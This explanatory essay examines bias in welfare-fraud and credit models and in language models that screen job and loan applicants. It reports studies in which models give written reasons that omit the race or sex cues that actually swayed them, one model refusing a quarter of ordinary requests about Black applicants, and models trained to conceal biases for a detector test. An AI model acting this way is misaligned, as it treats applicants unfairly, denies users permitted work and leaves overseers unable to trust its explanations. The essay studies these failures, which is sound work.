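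Rotterdam gave the reporters far more access than other governments had. Because they had the model itself, they could change one characteristic of an imaginary person and see how that affected the score. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised the score. The city had already suspended the model in 2021, after its audit office warned that it could produce biased results.

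The reporters showed that the model relied on traits that many people think shouldn't count, but they had less evidence about why those traits predicted a breach. Parents and people with poor Dutch may make more mistakes on complicated forms, in which case the label doesn't separate error from fraud. Caseworkers may also have looked harder at such people in the past, which would create a selective-labels problem in the records. To find out, the city would have to investigate a random sample of recipients, whatever their scores.

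Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications deserved a closer look, according to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. The model used 15 inputs, left out gender and nationality, and was simple enough for officials to see how each input affected a score. The city consulted experts and a council of welfare recipients, many of whom opposed the whole idea.

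The first version of Amsterdam's model, trained on about 3,400 past investigations, wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people. Engineers reweighted the training data, and the difference largely disappeared in tests. In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on about 1,600 real applications, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applications than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding the ones that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

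The reversal suggests that the balance the engineers had achieved held for the old records but not for new applicants. A model relying on a shortcut would behave this way, but chance could also have played a part, because dividing the pilot's 1,600 cases by group and then by outcome leaves small numbers. The project's engineers were careful and its operator wanted fairness, but the failure became visible only because the city ran a trial and was willing to act on the results.

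### The cases by diagnosis

In 2016 Amazon used data on cost and efficiency to decide which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery, and this system also fits the pattern of the commute model. As far as anyone knows, it did what Amazon wanted, but Narayanan cites an investigation which found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in the neighbourhoods that got the service.

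| System | Diagnosis | Did it defeat the operator's intention? |
|---|---|---|
| Health-care risk score | Label choice bias | Probably, since it was also poor at finding avoidable costs |
| COMPAS | Undetermined; possible label choice bias and external cost | No sign of it, since Northpointe defended the scores |
| Mortgage pricing | Undetermined; possible external cost | No sign of it |
| Thin credit files | Missing information | Yes, in that lenders lose good customers |
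| Earnest | Undetermined; the allegations fit all three failures | Unknown |
| Amazon's résumé screener | Undetermined; label choice bias or shortcut | Yes, if the reporting is right |
| Retorio | Shortcut, perhaps learned from a bad label | Unknown |
| Workday | Undetermined; the case continues | Workday denies any bias |
| Rotterdam | Undetermined; possible label choice bias and selective labels | Not at first, since the city chose the inputs |
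| Amsterdam | Undetermined; possible shortcut | Yes |
| Amazon's delivery areas | External cost | No |

"Spurious correlation" is a poor general name for what auditors have found. Only Retorio clearly relied on one in the strict sense, and even there the problem may come from the label the model was trained to predict. Amazon's screener, Earnest's model and Smart Check may also have relied on one. The best-documented case, the health-care score, involved a real causal link between illness and cost.

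It is harder to say how often a model went against its operator's intentions, because operators usually reveal those intentions only after someone has exposed the problem. A company that repairs its model may have always wanted a fair one, or it may want to avoid bad publicity. Narayanan observes that organisations have generally been willing to fix plain cases of algorithmic discrimination, but he doubts they would have done so without public scrutiny and the threat of lawsuits. Rotterdam's officials chose to include gender and language as inputs and later suspended the model. Whether the model was misaligned with the city's intentions in 2018 depends on whether the city's later regrets count as what it wanted then.

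Outsiders who see only scores and outcomes can't tell a bad label from a bad cue. Obermeyer and colleagues note that earlier researchers could only guess at mechanisms because they lacked the training data and the objective. Outsiders who alter an input, as Retorio's testers did, learn which cues change the score but not whether those cues predict anything. Even outsiders with the complete model, like the reporters in Rotterdam, don't know what investigators would have found among the people they didn't investigate.

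The systems in the table are also an unrepresentative sample. They became public because a hospital shared its records, a city handed over its code, employees talked to a reporter or somebody sued. A lender whose model works as intended and costs applicants money without their noticing has little reason to share its records or code.

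## Experiments on language models that screen applicants

Auditors can rarely test a company's hiring system on invented applicants, but they can easily do this with a *large language model*, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The model can read a job posting and a résumé and answer yes or no. Researchers can send it the same résumé thousands of times, changing only the applicant's name.

Bias in language models is also harder to attribute to incompetence. The college model had no rule against discrimination, but developers train language models to avoid it, and the models can explain why race shouldn't affect a loan. If such a model still treats Black and white applicants differently, it probably isn't because the rule was missing from its training.

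### Identical applications with different names

Economists developed this method to test human employers. In a 2004 experiment described in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), fictitious résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Gao, Jiang and Yan gave a similar test to 14 language models.

The experiment used 6,006 real American job postings and four pairs of invented candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and only their names differed. The model received written instructions to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to offer a phone interview.

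The gap in acceptance rates depends only on the pairs in which the two candidates get different answers. If the model accepts only the white-named candidate in *b* pairs and only the Black-named candidate in *c* pairs, the gap is (*b* − *c*)/24,024. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, so the gap was 2.1 percentage points. A large field experiment with human employers had found a gap of 1.6 points.

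Since only the name differs within a pair, it must have caused the gap. But names can also suggest age or social class, so a paired experiment with names can't prove that the model reacted only to race.

### Mortgage advice from GPT-4 Turbo

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications. It replied that it relied on objective criteria and did not consider personal characteristics. They then gave it 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022, each in six versions that labelled the applicant Black or white and gave one of three credit scores.

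GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants, and it suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points had an equally large effect on approval. All eight models in the experiment, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants.

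Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every request about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black one. When it refused, it often objected to the mention of race, even though the white applicants' forms also stated their race. Among the requests it answered, its approval rate was 9.8 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for white ones.

A lender probably wouldn't put an applicant's race in the prompt. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the stated race with names that most people perceive as Black or white, the gaps shrank to 1.3 points for approval and 0.10 points for interest.

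In slides for a January 2026 conference, Bowen and colleagues use 1,000 mortgages whose later repayment they could observe. Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often. Yet GPT-4 Turbo suggested interest rates 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with similar credit when the prompt stated their race, and there was no significant difference when it didn't. This suggests that the model was treating race as a spurious cue, unrelated to risk. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the estimated difference in late payment was 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of 4.2, so the data can't rule out a difference of several points either way. The sample also contains only loans that lenders approved.

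### Telling the model to use no bias

Telling a model to treat applicants equally is one way to find out whether it could have done so. Bowen and colleagues repeated every application with a sentence telling GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias in its decision. The approval gap vanished, and the interest rate gap fell by about 60%, from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points.

The instruction contains no information about any applicant, so GPT-4 Turbo must already have been able to approve Black and white applicants equally, but it didn't do so without the instruction. It was therefore misaligned under the definition that a misaligned system can do what its designers want but does something else. The prompt may be part of the cause, since it listed race alongside income and debt as if all three were relevant. But that can't explain the smaller gaps that names produced.

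The wording of the instruction mattered. Telling the model to comply with fair lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest-rate gap.

Anti-bias instructions also seem to work less well in more realistic settings. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four such instructions on models given real résumés from information technology workers. The instructions kept the racial gap close to zero when the prompt was simple. They then added ordinary details to the prompt, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no.

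The bias favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Two of the four instructions explicitly ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups, so the models weren't simply misreading an instruction to help them. Meta's description contained some language about diversity, but deleting it made little difference.

Asking the frontier models to write brief reasoning before answering removed the measurable racial gap. The gap returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

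Some of this fragility may come from how lenient the test was. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve and it marks one group down by a tenth of a standard deviation. The two groups' acceptance rates would differ by about 4 percentage points if the model accepted half of all candidates, but by only about 1 if it accepted 95%, because few candidates would be close enough to the threshold for the penalty to matter. With the simple prompts, the open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, which would have hidden some bias. But leniency doesn't explain everything. Mistral Small's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40%, which should have less than doubled the gap between groups, but the gap grew by more than that.

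### Removing race from inside the model

When an instruction fails, the model may be unable to ignore race, or it may be able to and not do so. Karvonen and Marks's second experiment helps to separate these possibilities. They changed the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network computes as it reads a text. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in these lists, so moving the numbers one way makes the text "more white" and moving them the other way makes it "more Black". Karvonen and Marks neutralised this direction in four steps:

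1. They fed the model artificial application texts that differed in the applicant's race and averaged the activations for each group, giving two lists, *r*₊ and *r*₋.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number by its usual spread, so that naturally large numbers wouldn't dominate. They then scaled the result to length 1. This gives the direction *u*.
3. They calculated the midpoint between the groups along that direction, *m* = ½(*r*₊·*u* + *r*₋·*u*).
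4. Whenever the model read a new application, they replaced each activation *v* with *v* − (*v*·*u* − *m*)*u*, which moves it to the midpoint along *u* and leaves everything else alone.

Suppose a layer produced only two numbers, with equal spreads, averaging (5, 2) for white applicants and (1, 2) for Black applicants. The direction is (1, 0), and the midpoint along it is 3. A white applicant's activation of (5, 7) becomes (3, 7), and so does a Black applicant's activation of (1, 7). This removes the difference associated with race but keeps the 7, which might represent the applicants' experience.

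Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender and applied both edits at every layer. In the four open models they edited, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. They also tested résumés that had no names but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college or at a mostly white one. Models had favoured the Black colleges' graduates. Karvonen and Marks had built the edit using names, but it also greatly reduced this preference, which deleting a column from a table can't do.

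The table shows what else changed. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Realistic acceptance rate before | Realistic acceptance rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

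The models kept most of their general knowledge after the edit, but the acceptance rate of Gemma-3 12B rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. That can't explain the whole rise, because if two equally large groups differ by 12 points, raising the lower one to match the higher adds only 6 points to the average. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient as well as fairer. The experiment didn't measure whether it still picked the right people, which an employer would want to know.

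The edit only removes information from the model, so the unequal treatment didn't come from an inability to read a Black or a white applicant's résumé. These models also "know" an applicant's race in Shah and colleagues' broad sense of the word, because the direction is the kind of thing their probe is meant to find.

The method needs access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a commercial model usually don't have. Someone also has to decide which trait to remove. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black applicants with white applicants and men with women.

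### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If they mentioned race whenever it affected a decision, an employer could catch the bias by reading that reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks looked for such mentions in settings where decisions were clearly biased and found none. They examined Claude 4 Sonnet most closely, using 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the applicant's race or sex. In one example, it recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" because her government experience would transfer to a technology company. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

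Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for hidden biases. Their software has one language model read a few applications and suggest features that might sway a decision. It then creates versions of each application with and without the feature, and gives both to the model under test. It reports a hidden bias if the feature changes decisions in a consistent direction and the tested model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to apply certain biases and conceal them, and the software caught 85% of them.

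Tests of seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions found hidden biases of about 2 to 6 points. Every significant hidden gender bias favoured women, and every significant one concerning race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when the applicant was described as belonging to a minority religion. In one case, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one version of the applicant and an acceptable risk for the other.

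xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, it sometimes gave diversity as a reason to accept someone. In loan decisions, it noted applicants' backgrounds and called them irrelevant, which the software also counted as disclosure. This standard is generous, because a model may still rely on a feature it calls irrelevant.

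Training a model to reason at length didn't reduce the number of hidden biases in the one comparison available. Arcuschin and colleagues found as many on loan applications in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as in a similar model without this training.

A model's written reasoning may be a plausible justification for a decision it reached some other way, so an omission doesn't show that the model is concealing anything. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning could be more reliable for difficult problems that a model can't solve without it. Screening a résumé doesn't require it. Whether or not the model is concealing the bias, an employer won't find it by reading explanations, but might find it by testing pairs of applications.

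### Are newer models less biased?

An early study suggested that bias was becoming less visible as language models improved, rather than shrinking as it should if it is a form of incompetence. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested 12 versions of five older models, including GPT-2 and GPT-4. They showed the models statements in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the speakers.

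The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they were more likely to convict these speakers and, in first-degree murder cases, to sentence them to death.

When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the adjectives the models most strongly associated with them were all positive, such as "intelligent", but those they associated with African American English were all negative, such as "lazy". Both models had been trained with human feedback, which seems to have improved what they said about Black people without changing how they judged someone who sounded Black. A test that used only direct questions would have shown the improvement and missed the remaining bias.

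Those models are several generations old, and the 2026 experiments by Gao and by Arcuschin don't test dialect. The closest recent evidence comes from Arcuschin and colleagues' experiments, in which two Gemma 3 models approved formally written loan applications 3 to 4 percentage points more often than informal ones.

Experiments with names gave different results. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names by 2.1 points, but Gao and colleagues found no significant gap in that direction in any of the 13 newer models. Nine of them favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, although two of these results could be due to chance given how many models they tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of 12 newer models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

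The gap changed direction in models from several companies, which suggests a change in how developers train them. Incompetence doesn't easily explain the reversal, because if models were gradually getting better at ignoring names, the gap should approach zero without passing it. However, only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, so the evidence for the starting point is thin.

OpenAI's models fit the incompetence account better. The gap went from 2.1 points in favour of white names in 2023 to 0.6 in favour of Black names in 2024, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) likewise found that both kinds of bias were largely under control in the latest GPT-4 and Llama models. But Gao and colleagues' prompts gave only the firm, job title, location and date, much like the simple prompts under which the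 models Karvonen and Marks tested looked fair. GPT-5.4-mini might also show a gap if someone added a careers page to the prompt and told it to be selective.

Larger models don't reliably have smaller racial gaps either. Among Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap and the much bigger Llama 3.3 70B had none. But Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, favoured Black names by 1 point.

The direction of the bias also depends on the task. In *FAIRE* (2025), a résumé-scoring test, Llama 3.3 70B gave lower scores to Black and Asian candidates, but the same model showed no racial gap in Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no test. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes widespread preferences for women, but also an experiment in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements when it judged candidates.

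Bias in loan decisions may have shifted in the same way as bias in hiring. The models in Bowen and colleagues' experiment, all from early 2024 or before, penalised Black applicants. In Arcuschin and colleagues' loan test, which used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured ethnic minorities by 6 points. The two experiments used different applications and prompts, so the change in models may not be the only reason for the difference.

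### Before and after later training

Developers train a language model in two stages. In *pre-training*, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. The second stage uses chosen examples and people's ratings to make it helpful and inoffensive. If the bias came from this second stage, the training that developers often call "alignment" would have caused it.

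In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten models that had completed both stages of training with versions that had completed only pre-training. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates across 177 occupations. The résumés stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status. The candidates also differed in qualifications, so Wang and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of each trait.

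Later training increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and it worsened the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. Working back from the published changes gives approximate levels:

| Comparison | Selected before later training | Selected after later training | Effect multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with men | 2.6% more often | 13.5% more often | 5.0 |
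| Black with white candidates | 1.9% more often | 10.0% more often | 5.1 |
| Disabled with non-disabled candidates | 3.4% less often | 8.4% less often | 2.5 |

Along with these increases, later training made the models respond far more strongly to everything else. They hardly responded to qualifications before it, and afterwards the weights on qualifications were 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Relative to the qualification weights, the weight on being a woman or Black grew by between a tenth and a half, and the weight on disability shrank by at least a quarter. Much of the amplification therefore comes from teaching the models to do the task. Applicants still face the full effect, because nobody screens résumés with a model that picks almost at random.

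Wang and colleagues' models slightly favoured women and Black candidates even after pre-training alone. This also complicates Gao and colleagues' explanation of GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias. They suggest that it reproduced patterns in its pre-training text and that later training has since pushed models the other way, in which case models with only pre-training should favour white men. Different models and explicit labels might account for the discrepancy, so it isn't settled how much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias came from the text.

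It is also unclear why later training helps some groups and harms another. Wang and colleagues examined the safety-related training examples for Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its data. Examples that advocated equality for disabled people were 34% less common than those about gender and 40% less common than those about race. This difference fits the results but doesn't prove the cause, since nobody retrained the model with a different mix of examples.

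The models may have learned to favour women and Black people because training rewarded answers supportive of these groups, even though the developers wanted the models to ignore race and sex. This would resemble goal misgeneralisation. Alternatively, the models may infer greater ability from the same achievements if a candidate probably faced more obstacles. Wang and colleagues found that the models gave women and Black candidates more credit for the same skills and experience, but leave open whether this reflects accurate beliefs about the candidates. If it does, race and sex aren't spurious cues here, though using them may still be unlawful or contrary to what the employer wants.

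### What employers and lenders use

All these hiring decisions are simulated, so the experiments can't show whether the favoured candidates would have performed better or worse. Arcuschin and colleagues' hiring test used a single job description, for a software engineer, and Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts had no detailed job description.

The results also depend heavily on the prompt, and employers rarely publish theirs. A company might use a language model only to summarise résumés, or combine its score with fixed requirements and a recruiter's judgement. A 3-point gap in the model's answers could then grow, shrink or disappear before the employer decides whom to interview.

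Lenders seem further from using such models this way. National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works* reports that they aren't relying on AI for key decisions about new mortgages. Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to underwrite mortgages with a general-purpose model, and chose the task partly because its strict regulation might have curbed the models' bias. They worry more about tools such as customer service chatbots, which routinely receive names and addresses.

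Hiring is a more immediate concern. Karvonen and Marks point to recruitment start-ups built around language models and to similar systems at LinkedIn and Indeed. Wang and colleagues note that human discrimination is concentrated among a minority of employers, but the patterns they found appear in models from every company they tested. If many employers adopted these models and followed their recommendations, disabled applicants could face the same small penalty almost everywhere they applied.
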